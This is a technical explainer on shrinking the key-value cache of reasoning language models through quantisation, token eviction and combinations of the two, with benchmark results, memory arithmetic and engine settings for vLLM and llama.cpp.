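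Voting doesn't reliably make up for these losses. With KIVI at 2 bits, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 41.0% to 32.1%. Its accuracy with a vote over 16 samples fell from 63.3% to 43.3%, a loss of six of the 30 questions.

Best-of-N with reliable tests can tolerate a larger drop in accuracy per sample. In the earlier example, four samples with a 30% chance of success each gave a 76% overall success rate. Eight samples with an 8-bit cache reach the same rate if each has a 16% chance, and 14 samples with a 4-bit cache reach it if each has just under a 10% chance. For programming tasks with good tests, a 4-bit cache can therefore be worthwhile even if it noticeably lowers the accuracy of each attempt.

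### Lossless coding

Compressing the cache without rounding saves less. Inference blog's *Speculative KV coding* (2026) estimates that a 16-bit cache holds about 11 bits of information per number, so a perfect code would shrink it by about 30%. In the running example with 4-bit weights, five full traces would then fit instead of four. Numbers stored at lower precision have much less redundancy to remove.

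The post's own method compresses the cache further by using a second model that takes less compute to run. This model reads the same text and predicts the main model's cache, and the software stores only the information needed to correct the prediction. The reported saving is up to about 4 times on top of FP8, or 8 times in total. But the second model must run again to restore the cache, and decoding reads the whole cache for every token, so the method is better suited to storing or moving an idle cache than to fitting more active samples on a card.

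### Settings in vLLM and llama.cpp

In vLLM, `--kv-cache-dtype fp8` turns on the 8-bit cache. Kurtić and colleagues recommend it as the default for anyone who needs a smaller cache. They consider `turboquant_4bit_nc` an option when memory is very limited, and advise against using the 3-bit versions without thorough testing.

The TurboQuant settings save less memory than their names suggest, because vLLM keeps the first two and last two layers at 16 bits. Muller and colleagues list the 3-bit version at 4.6 bits per number on Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B also has 36 layers, so the 4-bit version should take about 5.5 bits per number. With 4-bit weights, about 11 full traces would then fit instead of 14.

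KVarN is available as an add-on for vLLM, but Huawei Computing Systems Lab says its repositories contain code for papers and are supported on a best-effort basis.

llama.cpp has separate options for keys and values, `--cache-type-k` and `--cache-type-v`. The formats go down to 4 bits, but they don't use techniques designed for caches, such as special treatment of outliers, according to The Weekly Kaitchup's *TurboQuant* (2026). The format `q8_0` stores a scale for every 32 numbers and takes 8.5 bits, so seven full traces fit with 4-bit weights, one fewer than with FP8. The format `q4_0` takes 4.5 bits and fits 14.

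Each group in these formats lies within one token's vector, which works less well for keys. Keys are also more sensitive to low precision than values, so a sensible compromise is `q8_0` for keys and `q4_0` for values, which averages 6.5 bits and fits about ten traces. Muller and colleagues found that, with KIVI on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, more than 98% of the largest errors were in the keys. In vLLM's tests, TurboQuant with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values performed about as well as FP8.

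Before relying on any of these settings, a user should compare it with a 16-bit cache on the same questions:

- Use a few dozen questions from the actual task, with several samples each and the full length limit. Short answers and document searches miss the errors that build up during decoding.
- Record the length of the traces and the share that reach the limit, since compression can make a model write more.
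- Measure total tokens per second with the planned number of samples, after the traces have grown long.
- Run the test on the same GPU and engine version as the real job, and repeat it after an upgrade. Kübler and colleagues tested data-centre GPUs, and a consumer card such as the RTX 4090 may use different attention code.

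## Discarding cached tokens during generation

*Eviction* permanently deletes the keys and values of some tokens while the sample is still running. It keeps the rest at full precision, unlike quantisation, which keeps every token but stores it less precisely. The text of the trace stays complete, but the model can no longer attend to the deleted tokens. The cache stops growing once it reaches a fixed size, called the KV budget, so a trace of 30,000 tokens takes no more memory than one of 5,000.

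### A fixed budget for each head

Most methods for reasoning models follow a procedure that Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, describe. It has a budget of K tokens and a buffer for the most recent tokens, often 64 or 128 of them:

1. The sample generates enough tokens to fill the buffer.
2. If the cache is now over budget, each key-value head scores every cached token outside the buffer.
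3. The head keeps the K tokens with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
4. The sample continues, and the procedure repeats when the buffer is full again.

Deletion happens separately in each of Qwen3-8B's 288 key-value heads, so a token deleted from one head's cache may remain in another's. With a budget of 4,096 tokens and a buffer of 64, a 30,000-token trace goes through about 400 rounds of deletion. Deletion is permanent, so an old token has to score well in every round to stay in a head's cache.

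### Why sparse attention frees no memory

*Sparse attention* also limits the model to a small part of the trace at each step, but it selects that part anew every time and keeps the full cache in case a later step needs it. *RoCoKV* (Behnam, Sobhani and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Attending to about 512 tokens per step raised throughput on AIME 2025 by 38%. Because the full cache stays in memory, however, the 24 GB card would still hold only four full traces.

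Chang and colleagues found that their eviction method, VaSE, had almost the same average accuracy as SeerAttention-R, a sparse attention method with a trained selector, when both used the same share of tokens. VaSE scored 59.1% against 58.8% on Qwen3-4B, and 65.8% against 65.4% on Qwen3-14B. Sparse attention should have an advantage in accuracy because it stores every token and can still use those it skipped earlier, but the difference did not appear in these averages.

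### How the main methods score tokens

Three early methods supplied most of the ideas:

- *StreamingLLM* computes no score. It keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. Attention heads put a lot of weight on the first tokens whatever they say, and the model works badly without them.
- *H2O* adds up all the attention weight that a token has received since it entered the cache.
- *SnapKV* adds up only the weight from the last few queries, and smooths the result over neighbouring tokens.

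Newer methods adapt these rules to long reasoning:

- *R-KV* subtracts a penalty from SnapKV's score if a token's key resembles many other cached keys, so that the cache doesn't fill up with repetitions.
- *VaSE* reserves part of the budget for tokens whose value vectors have the widest range between their largest and smallest numbers. It fills the rest by a random draw in which a higher SnapKV score gives a better chance.
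- *TriAttention* estimates how much attention a token will receive from later positions.

*R-KV* (2025) reported nearly the same accuracy as the full cache when keeping 10% of it, and 105% of the full cache's accuracy when keeping 16%. Wang and colleagues later tested R-KV with Qwen3-4B on AIME, using a cache budget of about a quarter of the average trace length. It scored 49.4%, compared with 64.2% for the full cache. They had adjusted the balance between attention and redundancy in R-KV's favour, because its recommended setting scored 7 to 9 points lower on this model.

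VaSE's rule comes from an experiment on GSM8K with a budget of 512 tokens. When Chang and colleagues deleted the tokens with the widest value ranges, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 14.3%, about 39 points lower than with random deletion. Many traces looped without reaching an answer. Attention takes a weighted average of the values, so a token with unusually large values can affect the result even when its weight is small.

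TriAttention addresses a weakness of scores based on recent attention. Like most current models, Qwen3-8B represents a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key through an angle that depends on the position. The score between a query and a key then depends on the distance Δ between their tokens:

score = Σ |q_f| · |k_f| · cos(ω_f × Δ + φ_f), summed over all pairs *f*

Here |q_f| and |k_f| are the lengths of the pair in the query and the key, ω_f is the pair's rotation speed, and φ_f is the angle between the query pair and the key pair before rotation. Because of the rotation, only the latest queries point in nearly the same direction as upcoming queries, so SnapKV and R-KV have to score each cached token using only a few recent queries.

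*TriAttention* (2026) showed that, in most heads, nearly all queries point the same way before rotation, so one average query per head, measured in advance, can stand in for future queries. The method calculates each key's expected score at distances of 1 to 65,536 tokens ahead, averages the results and adds a term for variation between queries. The text used for the measurement hardly matters; the HTML of Google's homepage worked about as well as chat data.

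The tests included Qwen3-8B:

| Method and budget | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 57.1% | 40.8% |
| TriAttention, 4,096 tokens | 54.6% | 43.3% |
| TriAttention, 2,048 tokens | 42.1% | 32.9% |
| SnapKV, 2,048 tokens | 34.6% | 20.0% |
| R-KV, 2,048 tokens | 25.4% | 17.5% |

A budget of 4,096 appears to lower scores very little here, but the full-cache scores used for comparison are suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues point out that TriAttention's test code turns off the chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. With the template on, they measured 64.2% for the smaller Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 and 2026 combined.

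### Random Attention

Wang and colleagues reported in September 2026 that deleting tokens at random works about as well as choosing them by any of these scores, as long as the prompt stays in the cache. Their method, Random Attention, never deletes a prompt token. In each round of deletion, every head assigns a random number to each non-prompt token outside the buffer and keeps the tokens with the highest numbers.

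The experiments covered Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning on six tasks: MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025, AIME 2026, HMMT and LiveCodeBench. The cache budget was about a quarter of the average trace length, or a third for code. The main results compare Random Attention with SnapKV, R-KV, VaSE and TriAttention on three of the models, counting the two AIME years as one task. Random Attention was significantly better in 31 of these 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one. On the remaining model, Qwen3-14B, scored methods were significantly better than Random Attention in three of 20 comparisons.

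Most of Random Attention's 31 wins came against methods that can delete the prompt, so they are weak evidence about the value of scoring tokens. The comparison with TriAttention is more informative because both methods protect the prompt. Over 20 pairs of results, the difference ranged from 2.8 points in TriAttention's favour to 2.9 in Random Attention's, with an average of zero.

The table gives the results for the Qwen3 models on either side of Qwen3-8B in size.

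| Task | Budget | Qwen3-4B: full / random / TriAttention | Qwen3-14B: full / random / TriAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | 93.9 / 87.4 / 86.4% | 95.1 / 87.0 / 89.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2,048 | 56.2 / 53.0 / 53.3% | 64.5 / 62.8 / 62.5% |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 4,096 | 64.2 / 61.0 / 59.2% | 70.6 / 64.2 / 65.4% |
| HMMT | 4,096 | 46.2 / 43.8 / 43.7% | 55.7 / 50.5 / 49.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 3,072 | 80.7 / 74.4 / 75.5% | 85.6 / 82.0 / 84.3% |

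Eviction still lowers accuracy. Across all four models, Random Attention scored 1.2 to 8.1 points below the full cache. An 8-bit cache, which halves the memory, usually lowers accuracy by no more than 1 or 2 points.

Code is the main exception to Random Attention's tie with TriAttention, which led on LiveCodeBench by 2.3 points with Qwen3-14B and 2.8 points with Qwen3-32B. LiveCodeBench's prompts are on average six times as long as MATH-500's, and the longest take up half of the 3,072-token budget before any of the trace is stored. A small budget alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Random Attention kept up with TriAttention on mathematics and science at much smaller budgets. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause may be that code can define a name once and use it much later, but they haven't tested this. With Qwen3-32B, Random Attention's traces on LiveCodeBench were also 44% longer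 than TriAttention's.

### Throughput without scoring

Random Attention is faster because it deletes cached tokens without calculating anything first. In vLLM on an H200, with a 2,048-token budget and outputs of about 32,000 tokens, it generated 32 to 43% more tokens per second than TriAttention, and 1.6 to 2.7 times as many as the full cache.

The scoring takes about a millisecond per layer, but vLLM pauses the whole batch while it compresses one sample's cache. With 128 samples, it compresses about two caches per decoding step. On Qwen3-14B, each TriAttention compression delayed all the samples by about 15 milliseconds, while each Random Attention compression took well under one millisecond. With a single sample, the two methods differed by about 1%. Random Attention's advantage should therefore be smaller on a small card, which runs far fewer than 128 samples.

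Eviction can also slow generation. When outputs were only 8,000 tokens, Random Attention reached 52 to 96% of the full cache's throughput, because the H200 had enough memory for many full caches and the extra work of eviction brought no benefit.

### The prompt matters more than the score

To find out why random deletion works, Wang and colleagues gave the other methods the same protection for the prompt. The table shows accuracy in two of their settings before and after the change.

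| Method | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500: before → after | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 → 82.9% | 44.2 → 66.7% |
| R-KV | 81.0 → 81.2% | 63.6 → 65.5% |
| VaSE | 80.9 → 81.2% | 56.2 → 66.4% |
| Recent window only | 24.6 → 84.3% | 32.3 → 65.8% |
| Random deletion | 45.9 → 87.4% | 43.4 → 67.8% |

With the prompt protected, SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE were within about two points of each other, and none beat random deletion. The methods that gained most from this protection had been deleting most of the question. Each SnapKV head had kept only 11 to 22% of the prompt on average, while each R-KV head had kept 26 to 67%.

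The question appears only once, and the model may need a detail from it after thousands of tokens in which that detail received little attention. A score based on past attention can't predict this need, but always keeping the prompt leaves the detail in the cache. Losing such details also explains why random deletion did badly in several earlier studies, which let it delete prompt tokens.

### Repetition in the trace

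Randomly deleting tokens from the rest of the cache does little harm because the model keeps restating its intermediate results. If one copy is deleted, a later one usually remains.

The attention heads provide a second kind of redundancy. The team inserted a made-up fact, such as a variable's value, into real Qwen3-4B traces and asked for it 1,536 tokens later. They controlled which of the eight key-value heads in each layer kept the fact. The model gave the right value in 3% of trials when only the best single head kept it, 60% with two heads, 83% with three, and 99% with all eight.

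On real MATH-500 traces, however, removing this second kind of redundancy by making every head keep the same random tokens changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Repetition in the text therefore seems to be the main reason accuracy holds up when tokens are discarded at random, although the team inferred this and didn't measure how often traces repeat needed information.

Random deletion also favours recent tokens, because an old token has gone through more rounds. With a prompt of P tokens and a buffer of r, the chance that a given head still holds a token after n rounds is

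((K − P) / (K + r − P))^n

With a 4,096-token budget, a 200-token prompt and a buffer of 64, the chance that a token is still in a particular head's cache halves about every 2,700 tokens. A token from 10,000 tokens ago has an 8% chance of still being in that cache, and about a 49% chance of being in the cache of at least one of the eight heads in a layer.

This isn't enough for a fact that appears once in the trace and is needed much later. Wang and colleagues stated a passcode 57 rounds before asking for it. Random Attention never recovered it, while TriAttention recovered it in 2% of traces, VaSE in 34% and R-KV in 84%. R-KV probably did best because its redundancy penalty favours keys unlike the others. An agent that reads a file once and consults it for hours would need something like R-KV's rule, or a way to add such facts to the protected part of the cache.

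### Prefix Sliding

A simpler option is to keep the prompt and only the most recent part of the trace. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B without further training. The method resembles StreamingLLM but keeps the whole prompt instead of just the first few tokens. The speeds in the table were measured on a single H100.

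| Window | AIME 2025 accuracy | Average AIME trace (tokens) | GPQA accuracy | Tokens per second at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7% | 47,643 | 35.9% | 8,973 |
| 4,096 | 33.9% | 29,943 | 37.0% | 5,479 |
| 8,192 | 35.8% | 19,373 | 38.0% | 3,291 |
| 16,384 | 35.3% | 19,872 | 38.2% | 2,441 |
| Full cache | 34.2% | 19,158 | 37.6% | 1,477 |

A 4,096-token window almost matched the full cache's accuracy, but the AIME traces grew by 56%. It generated 3.7 times as many tokens per second as the full cache, so each answer still took a little under half the time. The 8,192-token window did not lengthen the traces and was nearly as fast per answer, but it uses about twice as much memory as the smaller window. Much of the accuracy at 4,096 may also depend on letting traces run well past 30,000 tokens. A 30,000-token limit would cut off some traces that eventually reach the right answer.

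Code again needed more memory. On LiveCodeBench, only a window of at least 16,384 tokens matched the full cache. The model would begin a function, reason in comments for thousands of tokens, and return to the function after its beginning had left the window.

Prefix Sliding and Random Attention both protect the prompt and don't calculate scores, but they keep different parts of the trace. Prefix Sliding keeps every token in a recent window and nothing older, while Random Attention keeps most of the recent tokens and a small sample of the old ones. Wang and colleagues compared the two policies in four settings at budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and Random Attention scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher in all of them.

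These differences are small enough that ease of implementation matters. A window deletes the same tokens in every head, so a paged engine can free whole blocks. Random deletion leaves gaps in every block, so the engine has to move the remaining entries together. But Muennighoff and colleagues wrote their attention code for Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, so it would need adapting for a consumer card.

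### Newer scores

Research on scoring continues. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AvoKV-E*, published in October, argue that earlier scores judge tokens too soon and overlook what their values contain. Their method waits until at least eight later queries have had a chance to use a token, then ranks it against the others:

score = 0.1 × attention − 0.9 × redundancy + 0.05 × size of value

Each term is the token's rank among the candidates, scaled from 0 to 1. On MATH-500 with the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, AvoKV-E scored 81.4% with a 512-token budget, compared with 76.6% for R-KV. At 256 and 1,024 tokens, it led by only 1.6 and 1.4 points. Removing the redundancy term lowered the score by 8 points at 512 tokens, more than removing the delay or value term did.

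These results don't settle whether a score is worth calculating. AvoKV-E protects only the first four tokens, so part of its advantage could come from keeping more of the question. Yu and colleagues didn't test random deletion with a protected prompt, and they ran R-KV at the recommended setting that Wang and colleagues had found much weaker on Qwen3-4B. They also didn't report throughput. The heavy weight on redundancy might help AvoKV-E find facts that appear only once, which would be a good reason to use it, but nobody has tested this.

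*Crystal-KV* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a token a point whenever it is among the most attended and lets the points fade over time. It reports 105% of the full cache's accuracy with 10% of the budget, close to what R-KV claimed a year earlier. The method needs the same comparison with random deletion that protects the prompt.

### The running example with a 4,096-token budget

With a buffer of 64 tokens, Random Attention's cache peaks at K + 128 tokens, because the method adds 64 new tokens before each deletion and does not delete the latest 64. For a budget K of 4,096, the peak is 4,224 tokens, or 0.58 GiB per sample, instead of 4.12 GiB for the full 30,000-token cache. The table compares this with the other ways of storing the cache for 30,000-token traces. The times are for 4-bit weights and a bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s.

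| Cache | Samples that fit with 16 / 8 / 4-bit weights | Minimum time for 16 traces | Minimum time for 64 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 16 bits | 1 / 3 / 4 | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Full, 8 bits | 3 / 6 / 8 | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Full, 4 bits | 6 / 11 / 14 | 11 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 4,096-token budget, 16 bits | 12 / 23 / 28 | 8 minutes | 28 minutes |

With tokens discarded, 16 samples take about as long as four did with a full cache. The smaller cache also leaves memory for better weights. Qwen3-8B at 8 bits can generate all 16 traces in one round of about nine minutes, and Qwen3-14B at 8 bits can run ten samples instead of one.

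At this point, time limits the number of samples more than memory does. Each sample adds about 0.62 milliseconds of cache reading to every step, however many others are running. A batch of 28 already generates about three quarters of the tokens per second the card could reach with unlimited memory. Doubling the memory at the same bandwidth would only cut the time for 64 traces from 28 minutes to 22. For majority voting, 28 answers are also close to the point where more votes stop helping.

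With Qwen3-4B and a 2,048-token budget on the H200, Wang and colleagues measured 9.5 milliseconds per step plus 0.415 milliseconds for each sample. The per-sample time is about six times what reading the sample's cache should take at the H200's peak bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Longer traces also add to the total time, and on AIME, Random Attention's traces were 9% longer than the full cache's with Qwen3-4B and 12% longer with Qwen3-14B. The extra tokens take no more memory once the budget is full, but the traces may reach the length limit.

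Whether evicting tokens to run more samples is worthwhile depends on how the user picks the answer. With reliable tests, 28 samples with a 5% chance each of being correct match the 76% success rate of four full-cache samples with a 30% chance each, so losing a few points per sample hardly matters. Voting is riskier, because eviction could change a question's most common answer from right to wrong. For voting on mathematics, an 8-bit cache is the safer first step, and eviction is worth trying if eight samples at a time are too few.

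Software for discarding tokens is less mature than software for quantisation. Wang and colleagues ran Random Attention through TriAttention's add-on for vLLM 0.19.0. The add-on can't handle preemption, so the engine crashes when a suspended sample resumes. Users therefore have to set `max_num_seqs` low enough to leave some memory spare and rule out preemption.

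## Combining lower precision with discarding, and detecting runaway traces

An engine can combine quantisation with eviction. If it rounds the cached keys and values of old tokens, each attention head can hold several times as many tokens in the same number of bytes, so the engine has to delete fewer of them.

### Trading precision for tokens

In October 2026, Li tested this trade with a method called BreadthKV. It keeps the prompt and the most recent tokens at 16 bits, stores older tokens at *b* bits in KIVI's format, and deletes the lowest-scoring tokens when a head goes over its budget. In the space that B tokens take at 16 bits, a head can hold

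160 + (B − 160) × 16 / (*b* + 0.5)

tokens of the trace. The 160 stands for the recent tokens, whose number varies between 128 and 191 because the method rounds older ones in blocks of 64. The 0.5 covers the scales and zero points. With B = 512, the recent tokens leave space for 352 older ones at 16 bits. At 2 bits, each old token takes 2.5/16 of that space, so about 2,252 fit, for a total of 2,412.

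| Budget B | Tokens at 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 1,411 | 1,769 | 2,412 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,232 | 4,109 | 5,689 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 14,154 | 18,153 | 25,350 |

The last row applies the formula to the running example's 4,096-token budget, which Li did not test. At 2 bits, that budget would hold most of a 30,000-token trace.

A measurement on recorded MATH-500 traces suggests why it might be worth giving up some precision to keep more tokens. Keeping a tenth of the tokens lost about 13% of later queries' attention weight even when the tokens were chosen using those queries' actual attention, and no scoring rule can do better. With 5% of the original bytes, choosing tokens by a simple score and storing them in 4 bits gave a smaller error in the attention output (0.16) than choosing them using later attention and storing them at their original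 precision (0.19).

### BreadthKV against eviction alone

Li compared BreadthKV with eviction alone on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B, at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. Both methods used SnapKV's scoring rule and nearly the same number of bytes. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, though Li did not test every model on all four.

BreadthKV was more accurate than eviction in 17 of the 18 settings, and its average gain across all 18 was 17.4 points. The exception was R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500 with the larger budget, where BreadthKV scored 86.2% and eviction scored 87.0%. The average gain was about 8 points for the two DeepSeek models and 36 for Qwen3-8B. The table gives the Qwen3-8B results, with the share of traces that reached the length limit in brackets.

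| Benchmark and budget | Full cache | Eviction alone | 4 bits and eviction | 2 bits and eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 512 | 74.2% (6%) | 12.9% (88%) | 35.8% (58%) | 62.1% (30%) |
| AIME 2024, 1,024 | 74.2% (6%) | 25.0% (74%) | 64.2% (30%) | 75.0% (10%) |
| AIME 2025, 512 | 65.4% (14%) | 5.8% (94%) | 21.7% (73%) | 41.2% (51%) |
| AIME 2025, 1,024 | 65.4% (14%) | 11.7% (82%) | 50.4% (45%) | 62.9% (19%) |
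| MATH-500, 512 | 94.8% (5%) | 73.0% (28%) | 84.8% (15%) | 90.4% (9%) |
| MATH-500, 1,024 | 94.8% (5%) | 81.8% (17%) | 92.2% (7%) | 93.4% (5%) |

These budgets are very tight. On AIME, 1,024 tokens is about 6% of Qwen3-8B's average trace, while Random Attention's tests kept about a quarter, so the table doesn't mean that eviction would collapse at 4,096 tokens. But a better scoring rule doesn't seem to solve the problem at small budgets, because BreadthKV also beat the best of six eviction methods, including random deletion, in 17 of 18 settings.

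The accuracy results come from simulated rounding, so they don't measure speed. Li timed a separate 2-bit attention program on an A800, a data-centre GPU, with 64 samples and cache sizes typical of the 512-token budget. Attention in one layer of Qwen3-8B took 0.59 milliseconds, compared with 0.16 for eviction alone and 3.6 for a full cache of 16,000 tokens. Unpacking 2-bit numbers takes arithmetic, so the time depended on the number of tokens rather than their size in bytes.

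At a budget of 1,024, a sample's cache peaked at 0.18 GB on average, so the 24 GB card in the running example could hold 64 samples at once. By the bandwidth formula, 64 full traces would take about 9 minutes, but with Li's program, attention alone would take about 23 minutes, even on the A800.

### Choosing the number of bits

Li chose the number of bits for BreadthKV by running the 2-, 3- and 4-bit versions on 60 older AIME problems, with four samples each, and keeping the most accurate version for each model and budget. In this trial, Qwen3-8B did best with 2 bits at both budgets. At 1,024 tokens, it scored 62.9% with 2 bits, 57.1% with 3 and 50.0% with 4.

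Measuring the error in the attention output takes less compute than generating whole traces, but the results were misleading. For Qwen3-8B, 4 bits gave a lower error than 2, yet 2 bits did better when the model generated whole traces. On another model, random eviction had 1.8 times the attention error of SnapKV's rule but the same accuracy.

The trial takes 720 traces, which may be more than the job itself. Always using 2 bits was only 0.4 points less accurate on average, which is within the margin of error. It did worst on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where it scored 7.5 points below the best width in one setting. Going below 2 bits failed: with a 1-bit version, 73 to 100% of traces ran to the length limit and accuracy was at most 12%.

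Two bits may not be the best choice at larger budgets. On the problems Li used for development, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did best with 2 bits at a budget of 256 tokens, 3 at 512, 4 at 1,024 and 8 at 2,048. This pattern is only a hint, since 4 bits beat 8 on AIME 2025 at 2,048 tokens. For a budget of 4,096 tokens, 4 bits or more is a reasonable starting point for the trial.

### Runaway traces

Most of the accuracy loss from eviction in Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B came from traces that never finished. On the two AIME years combined, with a budget of 512 tokens, 91% of Qwen3-8B's traces ran to the 32K limit under eviction, compared with 40% with BreadthKV and 10% with a full cache. These runaway traces almost never had a correct answer.

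Li describes a runaway trace from an AIME 2024 question about a lottery. With a full cache, Qwen3-8B solved the question in all eight samples, using 6,000 to 16,000 tokens. With eviction, five of eight samples hit the limit. In one of them, the model reached the right probability, 1/115, about 8% of the way through, then kept rechecking it, writing "the conditional probability is 1/115" 23 times before reaching the limit.

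A plausible explanation is that eviction deletes both the result and the record of checking it, so the model derives the result again, and the new derivation is later evicted too. A low-precision cache keeps several times as many tokens, so it still holds a rough copy of the check. Li has not tested this directly, but word counts from AIME 2024 are consistent with it. Traces under eviction contained 6.4 "wait"s per thousand tokens, compared with 5.0 for BreadthKV and 3.7 for the full cache.

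Runaway traces are hard to rescue. When Li raised the limit to 38,912 tokens, 22 of the 49 unfinished full-cache traces finished, but only 2 of the 437 unfinished traces under eviction did. Li also cut runaway BreadthKV traces short and made the model answer, which recovered about 15% of them on Qwen3-8B and almost none on the other models.

Runaway traces are also hard to detect from their wording. Li's detector looked for long exact repetitions and found them in only 14 of Qwen3-8B's 166 runaway traces, because the model rephrases each check slightly. Length is a cruder signal but easier to use. The best guide for setting a length limit is how long correct traces run with a full cache on the same task. A limit well below that range would remove slow but correct traces, the problem Mallappa found with cutting every trace at a fixed length.

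Fewer runaway traces don't always mean more correct answers. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the smaller budget, 39% of AIME traces ran to the limit with 4 bits and 17% with 2 bits, yet the 4-bit version scored higher, 41.9% against 37.9%. Two-bit rounding also lowered accuracy among the traces that finished.

### Longer traces at moderate budgets

Compression can lengthen traces even when accuracy looks healthy. *AbridgeKV* tested R-KV on 446 competition problems with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model:

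| Cache | Accuracy | Tokens generated | Traces at the 32K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 43.8% | – | 3.4% |
| R-KV, 4,096 tokens | 42.6% | +40% | 32% |
| R-KV, 2,048 tokens | 35.6% | +69% | 56% |

At 4,096 tokens, the 1.2-point loss was within the margin of error, but nearly a third of the traces were still running at the limit. The grading accepted answers from unfinished traces, which may have reduced the loss. R-KV took longer than the full cache to finish a problem, partly because of the extra tokens and partly because it compressed the cache every 64 steps.

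Easier problems show the same effect. In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-KV on MATH-500 with a quarter of the cache. The average trace grew from 3,269 to 4,538 tokens with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 4,410 to 7,892 with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In the worst case, 399 of the 500 problems took more tokens than before, so a few extreme traces can't explain the increase. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) also reports that several eviction methods produced longer outputs at small budgets.

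Zhu and colleagues propose controlling trace length and cache size together. A 30-million-parameter scorer rates each reasoning step. When the rating is high, their method compresses the cache harder and makes words such as "Wait" less likely, and it stops the trace once the model is confident of an answer. On Qwen3-8B this cut tokens by 46%, while average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 72.3% to 69.6%.

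### How longer traces cancel the saving

Peak cache size doesn't show the cost of a longer trace, but memory-time (the cache's bytes summed over all decoding steps) does. For a full cache and a trace of L tokens, it is about

c × L² / 2

where c is the number of bytes per token. If the cache stops growing at K tokens, it is

c × (K × L − K² / 2)

Each step reads the whole cache, so memory-time also equals the total cache data the GPU reads for the trace. Suppose Qwen3-8B with a full cache needs 15,000 tokens to answer a question. The table shows what happens if a 4,096-token cache budget makes the trace longer.

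| Cache | Trace length | Peak size | Memory-time (GB × steps) | Saving in memory-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15,000 | 2.2 GB | 16,600 | – |
| 4,096 tokens | 15,000 | 0.6 GB | 7,800 | 53% |
| 4,096 tokens | 21,000 | 0.6 GB | 11,400 | 31% |
| 4,096 tokens | 30,000 | 0.6 GB | 16,900 | none |

The peak is 73% lower in every compressed case. But if the trace doubles in length, the smaller cache occupies its memory for so long that the saving disappears, and the GPU also makes twice as many passes over the weights.

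In Li's AIME 2025 test with Qwen3-8B and a budget of 1,024 tokens, eviction alone used 17% of the full cache's memory-time, and BreadthKV used 10%. Both methods had the same byte budget, so the difference came mainly from trace length.

### Eviction or quantisation alone

Kim and colleagues also compared eviction and quantisation separately, on the Qwen3 models from their study of weights and samples. They evicted tokens using R-KV with budgets of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and quantised the cache to 2, 4 and 8 bits. Both methods gave better accuracy than an uncompressed cache for the same total memory. Eviction worked better for small models, and quantisation became competitive for larger ones.

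The paper gives two different sizes at which this changes. Its summary gives a 4B model with 8-bit weights (4.2 GiB), while the detailed section gives an 8B model with 8-bit weights (8.9 GiB). Both figures appear in the first version by Kim and colleagues, from October 2025, and in the version published at ICLR 2026.

The detailed results support the higher figure. Qwen3-4B with 16-bit weights takes 7.5 GiB, well above the lower threshold, yet it kept almost all of its accuracy with an 8,000-token budget. Quantising its cache to 4 bits lowered accuracy significantly. Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights takes 5.7 GiB, which is between the two figures, so a user of the running example should test both kinds of compression.

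Kim and colleagues forced every trace to a set length, so a model that would otherwise have kept checking its result used no extra tokens. This allows a clean comparison of memory but hides runaway traces, and eviction may look worse when the model stops on its own.

Their verdict on 2-bit storage is negative, while Li found it the best choice for Qwen3-8B. Two differences probably account for most of this:

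- *What 2 bits competed with.* Kim and colleagues stored every token at 2 bits. For 30,000 tokens, that takes about as much memory as 4,200 exact tokens, and eviction still works fairly well at that size. Li compared the methods at 512 and 1,024 tokens, where eviction alone breaks down.
- *How the numbers were grouped.* Kim and colleagues grouped both keys and values by channel. KIVI's tests had found that grouping values by channel at 2 bits ruins accuracy, and Li grouped them by token.

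Even in Li's tests, 2-bit precision outperformed only alternatives of the same size. At the 512-token budget, it scored 24 points below the full cache on AIME 2025.

### ThinKV and RDKV

BreadthKV stores all old tokens at the same precision. *ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues, 2025) varies the precision according to what the model is doing. It uses how concentrated the attention is to classify each stretch of 128 tokens as reasoning, execution (such as a calculation) or transition (doubt or a change of approach). It stores transitions at 2 bits and the rest at 4. At each new transition, it also shrinks every earlier stretch, first to 64 tokens, then to 32, 16, 8 and finally 4. Deleting the remaining four tokens as well made the model loop endlessly.

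With a budget of 1,024 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ThinKV generated 8,412 tokens per second on an 80 GB A100, compared with 298 for the full cache. Most of the speedup came from running 711 samples at once instead of 13. Accuracy stayed within a few points of the full cache on most models.

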